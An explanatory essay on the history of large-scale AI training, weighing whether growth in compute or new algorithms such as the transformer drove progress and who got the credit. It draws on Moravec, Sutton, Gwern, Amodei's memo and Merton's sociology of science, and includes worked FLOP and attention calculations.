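# Compute and Invention in AI: Who Originated Large-Scale Training and Who Gained From It

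## Background: compute, algorithms, and what it means to originate or to capture

Large-scale training means fitting a single neural network to an enormous body of text or other data, with far more calculation than earlier researchers could use. It produced the leading AI systems of 2026, nearly all of which use the transformer, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. The calculation is called compute, and the network designs and training procedures that turn it into ability are called algorithms. Researchers, companies and commentators, several of whom have a career or a fortune at stake, disagree about whether compute or algorithms contributed more, who thought of what first, and whether the people who profited are the people who had the ideas.

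### How a network learns from text

A neural network turns numbers that represent a piece of text into other numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called parameters, and adds up the results. The parameters start out random, so the first outputs are noise. Training is the search for better values.

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its task is to predict the next one. In *A History of Large Language Models*, Gundersen illustrates this with a Virginia Woolf sentence that begins "Intellectual freedom depends". Given only the word "Intellectual", the model produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word, "freedom". If that probability is 1 percent, the loss is about 4.6; at 50 percent it is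 about 0.7, and at 100 percent it is zero. Researchers call the average over many tokens the model's loss, and lower is better.

Back-propagation then works backwards through the layers and finds, for each parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. The training program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to more text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a study from OpenAI, describes a typical run of the time, which lasted 250,000 steps and processed 512 passages of 1,024 tokens at each step.

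This long first stage, on a large general collection of text, is called pre-training. Shorter stages follow, including reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Gundersen points out that next-word training is conceptually unchanged since Yoshua Bengio and colleagues applied it to a neural network in 2003. The scale of training and the design of the network have changed. The LSTM, which led in language tasks before 2017, processes text one step at a time. The transformer uses attention, which weighs every part of the input when computing each part of the output, and can process a whole passage in parallel during training. A design change counts as algorithmic progress if it lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. A method that needs a third of the compute to match an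 older one has a compute-equivalent gain of three.

### Counting compute

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. For a transformer the total follows from a short argument that Kaplan and colleagues set out. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because it has to work out how the loss depends on the parameters and also how it depends on the intermediate results in every layer. That adds 4N. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, and for D tokens

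C ≈ 6 × N × D.

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, is a convenient example because *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) gives the figures needed to calculate its training compute. The model has 174.6 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Six times 174.6 billion times 300 billion is 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine performing a quadrillion operations per second would need about ten years to do that many.

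The rule is rough because it leaves out the part of the attention calculation that grows with the length of the passage. Brown and colleagues estimated that this part is usually under 10 percent of the total for the models they compared. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) made a fuller count for Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with a longer context, and got 1.12 times the rule's figure. An error of that size hardly matters when the runs being compared differ by factors of a hundred or a thousand.

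Two adjustments to the compute estimate matter more for recent models. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and only that fraction counts. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists one such model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. For reinforcement learning, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds to the usual 6N a forward pass to generate each answer and another to check it against a reference model, for a total of about 10N per token.

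Parameter count alone can be a misleading guide to training compute. Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model in the *ÜberWeb* list, has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters but took over five times as much compute to train, because its makers trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it lists is for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. Companies often don't disclose these figures, so larger runs may exist.

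### What "scaling" can mean

When someone gets credit for "scaling", the word may refer to a prediction, a measurement or a decision to spend money.

The scaling hypothesis is the strong form of the prediction that more compute will suffice. It holds that simple neural networks will gain ever more general abilities as researchers make them larger and train them with more data and compute, without any deep new insight. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after GPT-3 appeared, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern describes this as an old belief of a few neural network pioneers. Gwern also cites Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had estimated decades earlier when computers would become powerful enough.

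Researchers measure the effect of scale by training many models of different sizes, recording the loss of each, and checking whether the results fall on a regular curve. An equation fitted to such a curve is called a scaling law. Even an accurate curve may not settle the broader prediction about scale, because it describes loss only within the tested range, and loss is not the same as the ability to write a program or prove a theorem. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end of their curves but noted that the improvement must flatten out eventually. Someone can also believe in scaling generally and distrust the curves. Gwern had suspected from other large models of the period that the gains were already tailing off, and expected further growth to be hard to justify by 100 billion parameters, so GPT-3 surprised him.

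Gwern estimated that training GPT-3 cost around $5 million and guessed that models with trillions of parameters would need budgets of perhaps $10 million to $100 million. Even with the scaling curves available and the scaling hypothesis looking better than ever, Gwern thought it unlikely that many organisations would change course, let alone start an arms race, but they did both. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates, in which the most expensive training run goes from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions now, with wide uncertainty on each figure.

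Different people may do these things even within one project. The GPT-3 paper's list of contributions credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with the initial prediction that a giant language model would keep improving, and McCandlish with leading the analysis of scaling. It says Ilya Sutskever was an early advocate of scaling up this general type of model, Dario Amodei designed and led the research, and six others tuned the computer clusters. OpenAI drew up the list at the time, so it is better evidence than a later recollection, but it is still an interested party's account of its own staff.

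### Originating and capturing

The question of who originated an idea is similarly ambiguous. The originator may be the person who first stated the idea, first demonstrated it in a working system, or first made it work at a scale where it changed practice. These steps can be years apart.

Neural language models show how long an idea can wait for enough computing power. Gundersen writes that researchers, notably Geoffrey Hinton, were explicitly discussing in the 1980s the principle that a network can generalise by spreading its representation of a thing over many numbers. Bengio and colleagues demonstrated it on language in 2003. In 2012, Andriy Mnih and Yee Whye Teh reported that such models were used far less than simple word-counting methods because training took weeks even on moderate amounts of data. Neural networks took over language work only once people could train them on a much larger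 scale. Image recognition had a similar delay. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained convolutional networks, a design suited to pictures, in the 1980s, but much of the field was not convinced until 2012, when one was trained on graphics chips with a very large set of photographs.

A model can be the first at its scale without having a new design. Brown and colleagues describe their method for GPT-3 as similar to that of the previous model, GPT-2, with "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training. Whether that makes GPT-3 less of an origin depends on whether "first" refers to the design or to the scale.

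A party captures the value of an invention when it ends up with profit, ownership, control or reputation from it. Ownership may be of a patent, a trained model or shares in a company. Control is the power to decide who can run a system, for what purpose and on what terms. One party seldom gets all four. An employed inventor may become famous while the employer holds the patent, and an investor can make a great deal of money with no say over the product. A company that publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, gains standing among developers but gives up most of its control over what they do with it.

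Scientists and companies also capture the benefits of their work in opposite ways. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), the American sociologist Robert Merton pointed out that a scientist establishes ownership of a finding by giving it away. Colleagues use it freely and credit the scientist in return. A company that depends on selling a product may lose its advantage if it gives its findings away.

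### Two ideas from the sociology of science

Merton also supplied the two concepts most useful for sorting out quarrels over credit.

The first is multiple independent discovery, in which scientists unaware of one another's work reach similar results, sometimes at the same time and sometimes years apart. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) treated as a landmark the list of some 150 cases that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled in 1922. He went further than they had with his 1961 hypothesis, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", even those that seem to have a single author. On this view, once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people work on a problem, somebody will solve it.

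Merton qualified this by noting that nobody knows how many people, of what ability, must work on a problem before its solution becomes likely. If too few do, the discovery may be "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. He also thought the extra discoverers were useful, because published findings often go unnoticed and a repetition makes other scientists more likely to take up the idea. He still thought genius mattered, because an outstanding scientist makes discoveries that many lesser scientists would otherwise have made between them, later.

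He also had a rule of thumb for judging the participants. When a biographer says that a subject cared nothing for priority, there is a fair chance that the subject will be in a priority dispute a few pages later. The French neurologist Charcot's eulogist said that he never thought of claiming priority, but some thirty pages later Charcot is insisting that he was the first to recognise a form of goitre.

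The other concept is the Matthew effect, named after the verse in Matthew's gospel in which those who have receive more. Merton used the term in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) for the tendency of eminent scientists to get too much credit, and unknown ones too little, for comparable work. It occurs mainly in joint papers and when several scientists independently make the same discovery. Much of the evidence came from Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who had little reason to invent a bias in their own favour. The paper is itself a fair example of the effect, since Merton later conceded that he had drawn so heavily on Zuckerman's material that she should have been his co-author.

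The biologists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby provide a cleaner case. They published two joint papers back to back and swapped the order of their names. The paper with Lewontin's name first collected about 525 citations, and its companion about 310. Lewontin, unlike Hubby, was already well known to readers. But one paper gave a method and the other its results, so fame may not explain the whole gap.

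Recognition also brings scientists better facilities, which help them do the work that earns further recognition. Merton called this process cumulative advantage. Access to facilities is important in a field where the decisive experiments need very large computers.

### Timeline

- 1991: Jürgen Schmidhuber, in Munich, describes a network that sets the fast-changing weights of another, later the basis of a priority claim.
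- 2003: Bengio and colleagues train a neural network to predict the next word.
- 2012: AlexNet wins an image-recognition contest with 15.3 percent error; the runner-up has 26.2 percent.
- 2014: Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio add attention to a translation network.
- 2017: Google researchers publish the transformer.
- 2018–2019: OpenAI trains its first GPT, with about 100 million parameters, then GPT-2, with 1.5 billion.
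- January 2020: Kaplan and colleagues publish scaling laws for language models.
- May 2020: OpenAI announces GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters.
- November 2022: OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public.
- July 2025: xAI releases Grok 4.
- November 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 sets a record on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report.

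### Three views of the credit

One view holds that growing compute drove progress in AI and that clever designs mattered much less. Many people associate this view with "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Another view gives the main credit to the inventors of new algorithms, without whom the extra compute would have achieved little. A third holds that the ideas and the machines were available to many, and that the credit belongs to those who committed money and staff to very large training runs before anyone could be sure they would succeed.

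## The view that more compute drove the progress

People who give compute most of the credit for modern AI argue that a simple, general method using a lot of compute eventually beats a cleverer method using less, so the supply of compute determines how fast the field advances. This argument is about fifty years old, and the people who make it rarely say that algorithms are useless.

### Moravec's hardware argument

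In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976), then a student of AI founder John McCarthy at Stanford, blamed the field's slow progress on computers that were about a million times too weak. He got the figure by comparing human vision with the laboratory's PDP-10 mainframe. He estimated that the optic nerve has about a million fibres, the eye handles about ten images a second, and the visual cortex is thick enough to apply a thousand simple operations, such as edge detection, to each image. That makes 10,000 operations a second on million-point images. The PDP-10 took 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times slower. A separate estimate, based on the number of neurons in the brain, also came to about a million.

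Moravec compared AI research to the early history of flight. Inventors with weak engines struggled however carefully they designed their wings, and the details of aerodynamics were easier to work out once a clumsy aeroplane was in the air. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. Programmers with slow computers had to look for efficient solutions that might not exist, while those with fast computers could try inefficient ones, compare them by experiment and improve the best.

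An unsigned critique from the same month, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), survives in a computer file with McCarthy's initials. The critic doubted that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and thought that a good enough program might achieve it on the computers of the time. McCarthy was known to hold this view, and Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls him joking that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Still, the critic granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase in processing power.

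The critic also used Moravec's own arithmetic to dispute his claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and merely impractical. Even a slow computer can run a known method, so if the method existed, somebody should have been able to demonstrate it. Applying all thousand operations to one large picture should take the PDP-10 about 160,000 seconds, just under two days, and a newer model about nine hours.

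That is a good objection to the claim that solutions were already known, but a weaker one to the claim that computing power was the bottleneck, because researchers need many trials to find a method and programs that learn need many examples. At two days per picture, a program would have needed over 5,000 years to learn from a million pictures.

Moravec himself came to favor machine learning. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he observed that the best vision programs on computers running a million instructions a second were hand-crafted. At a hundred million, programs had so many adjustable parameters that automatic learning set them better than programmers could. Character-reading programs had changed in the same way. Those of the late 1980s relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters, while their successors learned typefaces from examples. So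 cheaper computing sped up the old programs and also changed which kind of program worked best.

His forecasts changed more than his argument did. In 1976 he expected human-equivalent computing power to be available within ten years for a million dollars. By the mid-1980s he had moved the date to 2020 or 2030. He explained in 2004 that the computers available to AI researchers had stayed at about a million instructions a second until around 1990. The 1998 paper put the requirement at 100 trillion instructions a second and predicted that machines costing about $1,000 would reach it in the 2020s. That prediction was close. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022 at $1,599, performs about 83 trillion arithmetic operations a second, though an operation and an instruction are only roughly comparable.

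Moravec was wrong that AI would have to wait until computing power was cheap. He thought nobody would tie up a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one human when ordinary humans were plentiful, but companies spent that much and then far more, well before a desktop computer could have done the same work.

### Graphics chips and AlexNet

The first big increase in computing power came from cheap graphics chips made for video games. These chips perform the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, which is nearly all the computation a neural network involves. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng (2009) trained networks on an Nvidia GTX 280 gaming card up to 70 times as fast as on a dual-core processor. For a network with 100 million parameters, that cut the training time from several weeks to about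 a day.

Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier and colleagues (2010) used the same model of graphics card for *Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition*. They trained a plain network with ordinary back-propagation, both decades old, but made the network large and stretched and rotated the training images to get more of them. The error rate on a standard test of handwritten digits fell to 0.35 percent, the best result up to then. This is one of the clearest examples for the compute view, although the problem was small.

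In a Google project described in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2012), Quoc Le, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 ordinary processor cores. They showed it ten million unlabelled images from YouTube videos, and one of its units came to respond to cats' faces. Ng also worked on that project, and the following year he and other researchers trained a network of similar size in a couple of days on three machines with graphics chips.

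Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, on two GTX 580 gaming cards with three gigabytes of memory each. The model had 60 million parameters, and training took five to six days. Gwern puts the list price at $500 a card and the whole computer at perhaps $1,500. They wrote in the AlexNet paper that their results should improve simply with faster chips and bigger datasets.

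AlexNet supports the compute view because it trained an old convolutional design on new hardware. But how much computing power helped depended on the method. Google had far more hardware in 2012 and made less difference to image recognition. Krizhevsky and his colleagues also had over a million labelled photographs, a design suited to pictures, and dropout, a recent technique that switches off random parts of the network during training so that it memorises less.

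### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made this into a general rule in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He starts from the steady fall in the cost of computing. Because a research project is short, researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed, and they then get the quickest gains by building in what people know about the problem. Over a somewhat longer period, far more computing becomes available, and general methods that can use it overtake the specialised ones. Sutton concludes that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation."

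His evidence is a series of cases in which methods that relied on computation beat methods built on human knowledge. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical programs beat programs that drew on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers first used methods that looked for edges and cylinders, and later abandoned them for deep networks.

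New Savanna (2026), a blog, quotes a vision researcher who spent months at Oxford designing networks by hand. In early 2021, a simple system with vastly more pre-training compute outperformed those networks. The researcher spent an afternoon walking round the University Parks in shock, then became an enthusiast for compute and traced the idea back to Moravec.

Sutton contrasted general methods with methods that have human knowledge built in, though people often cite him as if he had contrasted compute with algorithms. The two general methods he thought could scale without limit, search and learning, are families of algorithms, and he acknowledged that modern vision networks still build in convolution. One can accept everything in the essay and still give great credit to whoever finds a better general method. Sutton also had in mind growth in computing power that comes from cheaper chips.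 The largest training runs have grown fivefold a year, which is too fast for cheaper chips alone to explain, so the rest of the growth required more spending.

### The scaling hypothesis

In 2020, after GPT-3 appeared, Gwern applied the idea to language models. He distinguished a strong and a weak version of the scaling hypothesis. In the strong version, size, data and compute are enough once researchers have a design that scales, such as attention or convolution. In the weak version, which he attributed to Google's laboratory DeepMind, compute helps researchers search for the right algorithms, but they must still invent and tune the parts of a mind one by one.

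The strong version of this view needs an explanation of why predicting text should lead to anything like intelligence. Gwern argues that a model learns the easy patterns first. Learning letter frequencies, spelling and common word pairs greatly reduces its prediction error. Later gains are tiny and require harder kinds of knowledge. Prediction error is measured in bits per character of text, and a model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" for a named person, instead of guessing, reduces its error by less than 0.02 bits per character. People get down to about 0.7 bits per character. To close the remaining gap with people, a model would have to know that ice cream in a freezer doesn't melt, keep track of who is dead, and follow what the people in a story believe about one another.

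Gwern had found this argument hard to fault but still doubted it, because there might not be enough text in the world, or models might go on absorbing surface facts without ever learning anything deeper. GPT-3 persuaded him because its error kept falling as forecast and it could learn new tasks from a few examples, which nobody had designed it to do. He then adopted a very strong version of the compute view, suggesting that the older recurrent networks would probably have worked too and that the transformer was mostly a gain in efficiency. He did concede that large recurrent networks are much more expensive to train. If the difference in cost is large enough, they would not have been a practical alternative.

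### Amodei's "big blob of compute"

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, had written down a similar theory before either essay appeared, but almost nobody could read it. He described how he arrived at it in a 2023 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. AlexNet convinced him that neural networks were starting to work, and he joined Andrew Ng's group at the Chinese company Baidu to build a speech recogniser. He was new to the field, so he tried the obvious things: more layers, longer training and more data. The results improved consistently, which he called beginner's luck. Between 2014 and 2017 he saw the same pattern in game-playing and robotics, and Sutskever encouraged him to think it was general.

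He set this out at OpenAI in an internal memo, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In a 2026 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he gave its message as that cleverness and new techniques don't matter very much and a few other things do. He thought he had listed seven:

1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, including how broad a range it covers
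4. the length of training
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching a goal by reinforcement learning
6. normalisation
7. conditioning

He described the last two together, as ways to keep the arithmetic numerically stable in a very large network.

Amodei had given Patel a different list in 2023. It included the number of parameters but not the length of training, and he had forgotten one item. Unlike the 2026 list, it also included network design among the conditions for success, under an entry called symmetries, by which he meant that a network's design must suit the structure of its data. He put the transformer under this heading, and said that an LSTM can't look back over the whole of a long text, so the compute "doesn't flow". He still thought that a better design removes an obstruction rather than supplying power. But he expected an LSTM to improve at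 a different rate as it grew, and so conceded more to the importance of design than Gwern did in discussing efficiency.

The date of the memo is also uncertain. In 2026 Amodei told Patel that he had held the hypothesis since 2017, and that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote it down. OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, but he may have been thinking of it as a project inside OpenAI, because elsewhere in the interview he speaks of Alec Radford working on it in 2017. He also said that *The Bitter Lesson* followed "a couple years later", which fits 2017 better, since Sutton's essay is from March 2019. In 2023 he couldn't remember whether the transformer paper, of June 2017, had appeared just before the memo or just after. A date between mid-2017 and mid-2018 would fit most of these recollections and would precede Sutton's essay.

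The memo could settle the matter, but it appears never to have been published. In 2023 Amodei said that he still hadn't made it public and probably should, for historical reasons. He had shown it to only a few people, partly because he was influenced by a book about the physicist Leo Szilard, who kept his early work on nuclear chain reactions secret. Merton observed that scientists establish their claim to a finding by making it public, which Amodei had not done. Until the memo is published, the claim that he had the idea before Sutton rests on his memory, and he has given two versions of the list.

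### Sutton's objection to language models

Amodei says his hypothesis is basically the same as Sutton's, but Sutton doesn't accept language models as an example of his lesson. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn to imitate what people have written, and that this is another way of putting human knowledge into a machine. They use enormous amounts of compute, but their supply of text is limited. He expected systems that learn from their own experience, by acting and seeing what happens, to eventually overtake them. In 2019 he had already written that AI agents should make discoveries as people do, and not merely "contain what we have discovered".

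Patel put a version of the objection to Amodei in 2026, noting that it might not be exactly Sutton's. The argument was that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars of data and specially built practice environments to learn how to use a spreadsheet or a web browser. If developers have to train such skills into a model, they may be scaling the wrong thing.

Amodei answered that reinforcement learning is developing as pre-training did. As he recalled, GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. For instance, it could continue a list of house sizes and prices in roughly the right proportion. Reinforcement learning started with mathematics contests, moved on to programming and is now spreading to many other tasks. Each doubling of training time raises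 scores by about the same number of points. On this account, the practice environments are meant to provide variety, not to cover every skill.

He admitted that it remains unexplained why models train on trillions of tokens when no human hears or reads anything like that many words. He suggested that pre-training partly substitutes for evolution, since a model, unlike a baby, starts from random numbers. He guessed that the puzzle probably doesn't matter.

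He may be right about building useful systems, but it matters more for the question of credit. If a language model gets much of its ability from what people wrote, some of the credit that goes to compute belongs to the text. Two of the seven items on Amodei's own list are about data.

### The reported stall of 2024

In late 2024, it seemed that more compute might be yielding smaller gains. The Information, a technology news site, reported in November that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off, and said in a December lecture that pre-training as people knew it would end because there is only one internet to learn from. His opinion carried weight because he had been one of the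 earliest believers in scale, though he had also just founded a company that needed investors to believe in a different approach.

Amodei had described such a case to Patel in 2023. He thought it unlikely, but if a much bigger model in 2024 turned out no better, he would suspect next-word prediction, because the few words that matter most for a hard programming task might contribute too little to the loss for the model to learn them properly. He would then turn to some kind of reinforcement learning. The laboratories were already doing so. In September 2024 OpenAI had released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and its scores rose with more of that training and with longer reasoning.

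AI progress did not stall overall. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was ahead of that trend and five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Those scores refute the prediction that AI would stop improving, but not the narrower reports about pre-training, because an index of abilities can't separate the effect of longer pre-training from that of the reinforcement learning after it. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that pre-training was still producing gains, but he heads a company that sells the results. His hypothesis could also have survived either outcome, because it treats reinforcement learning as one more objective to use compute on. A critic could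 instead see a change of method that came just as the old one was running short of text.

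## The view that new algorithms drove the progress

People who give algorithms the main credit see the turn to reinforcement learning in 2024 as part of a normal pattern. A method drives progress for some years, then adding compute starts to improve results less, and somebody has to find another method before a bigger budget makes sense again. On this view, compute can turn a modest ability into a large one, but inventors have to supply the ability first, and some designs improve so little with more compute that the extra is mostly wasted.

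The best example for this view is the transformer. At a 2024 conference, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told seven of the transformer's eight inventors that "everything that we're enjoying today can be traced back to that moment," according to the company. He was flattering his guests, but his company sells AI chips, so he had little commercial reason to give an algorithm so much of the credit.

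### Why an LSTM cannot use thousands of chips well

An LSTM keeps a running summary of the text so far, a list of numbers called the hidden state, and updates it at every token:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, hₜ₋₁ is the state after the previous token, and f is the function the layer computes. The network needs the state after token 999 before it can compute the state after token 1,000, and the same is true of every earlier token, so adding chips doesn't reduce the number of steps it must run in sequence.

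They can work on different passages at the same time, which helps up to a point. In the typical run that Kaplan and colleagues described, each training step used 512 passages of 1,024 tokens. An LSTM layer can process the first token of all 512 passages together, then the second token of each, so it works on at most 512 tokens at once. Spread over a thousand chips, that is about half a token per chip. An attention layer can process all 524,288 tokens together, or about 524 per chip. Having so few tokens per chip also makes the LSTM's chips less efficient, because a chip is efficient when it fetches a block of parameters from memory once and uses it on many tokens.

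Adding more passages would give the chips more to do, but *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, points out that memory limits how many a machine can hold. Engineers can also divide the arithmetic of a single step among several chips, but the chips then have to exchange results at each of the 1,024 steps, and the exchange soon takes longer than the arithmetic.

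The distance between words is a separate problem for an LSTM. Information about the first word of that passage goes through 1,023 updates before it can affect the last word, and any of those updates may overwrite it. Attention connects the two words directly.

ByteNet and ConvS2S, two translation systems that came shortly before the transformer, also processed every position in parallel, using convolution instead of attention. But the number of operations they needed to relate two words grew with the distance between the words, linearly in ConvS2S and logarithmically in ByteNet, while in the transformer it stays constant.

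The drawback is that attention compares every token with every other. For a passage of n tokens, each represented by d numbers, Vaswani and colleagues put the work in an attention layer at roughly n² × d operations, against n × d² for a recurrent layer such as an LSTM. At d = 512, the width they used, attention needs about a tenth as much work as a recurrent layer for a sentence of 50 tokens, but nearly 200 times as much for a passage of 100,000. The tradeoff was good for translating sentences but much less obviously so for processing whole books.

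### The attention formula, with an example

The calculation fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The network multiplies each token's list of numbers by three sets of learned parameters to produce three new lists, a query, a key and a value. The query and key determine how much one token affects another, and the value holds the information that passes between them. In this formula, Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, with one row per token, and d is the length of each query and key.

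The ᵀ means that K has its rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ is a table of scores for every query against every key. The network computes each score by multiplying the matching numbers in the query and the key and adding up the results, then divides it by √d. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total for the row. Multiplying these weights by V gives each token a weighted average of the values.

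Take the phrase "the river bank", with made-up numbers and d = 4. Suppose the first number in each value measures a connection with water and the second a connection with money. (In a trained network the numbers seldom have such tidy meanings.)

| Word | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| river | (2, 0, 0, 2) | (1, 1, 0, 1) | (10, 0) |
| bank | (1, 2, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (4, 4) |

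"Bank" starts out evenly balanced between water and money. Its query scores 0 against the key for "the". Against "river" it scores 1×1 + 2×1 + 0×0 + 1×1 = 4, and against its own key it scores 2. Dividing by √4 gives 0, 2 and 1. Raising e to those powers gives 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245. The output for "bank" is

0.090 × (0, 0) + 0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.245 × (4, 4) ≈ (7.6, 1.0).

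The network now represents "bank" as mostly related to water. The same steps give about (3.2, 1.7) for "the" and (8.3, 0.4) for "river". None of the three results depends on another, so different chips can compute them at the same time.

Without the division by √d, the weights for "bank" would have been much more lopsided, at 0.016, 0.867 and 0.117. The effect grows with longer lists, because a sum of more products tends to be larger. When one weight is close to one and the others are close to zero, small changes to the parameters barely alter the output, so training gets little information about how to adjust them.

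In the full transformer, Vaswani and colleagues ran eight attention calculations, called heads, side by side in each layer. Each head worked on lists of 64 numbers, so that one could follow grammar, for example, while another matched a pronoun to its noun. After attention, a small ordinary network processed each position separately. The original model had six such layers to encode the source sentence and six to produce the translation. They also added numbers marking each word's position, because the attention formula does not account for word order.

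The decoder, the half of the transformer that writes, sets the scores for later words to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so "river" can draw only on "the" and on itself. The network can then practise predicting every word of a passage at once without having the answers among its inputs. It can do this only in training, when the whole text already exists. When generating text, it still produces one token at a time, and "Attention Is All You Need" lists less sequential generation among its goals.

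### What the 2017 experiments found

The task was translation from English into German and French, on a standard public test. The German training set had about 4.5 million pairs of sentences, and the French one had 36 million. BLEU, the score in the table, measures how much a translation's wording overlaps with a human translator's. A higher score is better. An ensemble combines several trained models.

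| System | German BLEU | French BLEU | FLOP, German | FLOP, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT + RL, recurrent | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, convolutional | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Mixture of experts, recurrent | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
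| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The team trained both sizes on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, taking 12 hours for the base model and three and a half days for the big one. GPT-3 later used about 14,000 times as much compute as the big model.

The German results are among the strongest evidence for the algorithm view. The base transformer beat the best earlier ensemble with about a twenty-third of its training compute. The FLOP figures are estimates, calculated by multiplying training time by the number of chips and each chip's speed, and the older systems ran on different hardware. Even if the estimates were off by a factor of two or three, the gap would still be large.

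The French results are more mixed. The base model did worse than all the earlier systems in the table. A larger version of the same design, with over three times the parameters and seven times the compute, set a record for a single model, so size mattered a good deal even in the paper that made the case for a new design. The paper's abstract and results table give the record score as 41.8, but its text gives 41.0, which would put the big transformer slightly behind the ConvS2S ensemble.

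"Attention Is All You Need" also tested the transformer on working out the grammatical structure of English sentences. With little tuning and only 40,000 training sentences, the model scored 91.3 on a standard measure, close to the 91.7 of the best comparable system, which was an early sign that the transformer could do more than translate.

Much of the transformer came from other people's work. "Attention Is All You Need" cites earlier papers for the shortcuts between layers, the normalisation, dropout and the training procedure, and researchers had used attention for years, though usually alongside a recurrent network. The paper's claimed novelty was a translation network that relied on attention alone. The team arrived at this design partly by removing parts of the model to see how much worse it would get, and was surprised when it improved, as Llion Jones, one of the eight authors, recalled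 on NVIDIA's panel.

### How the eight authors divided the work

A footnote on the paper's first page declares equal contribution and a random order of names, then lists what each person did:

- Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention, in which the words of a text attend to one another, and started the effort to test it.
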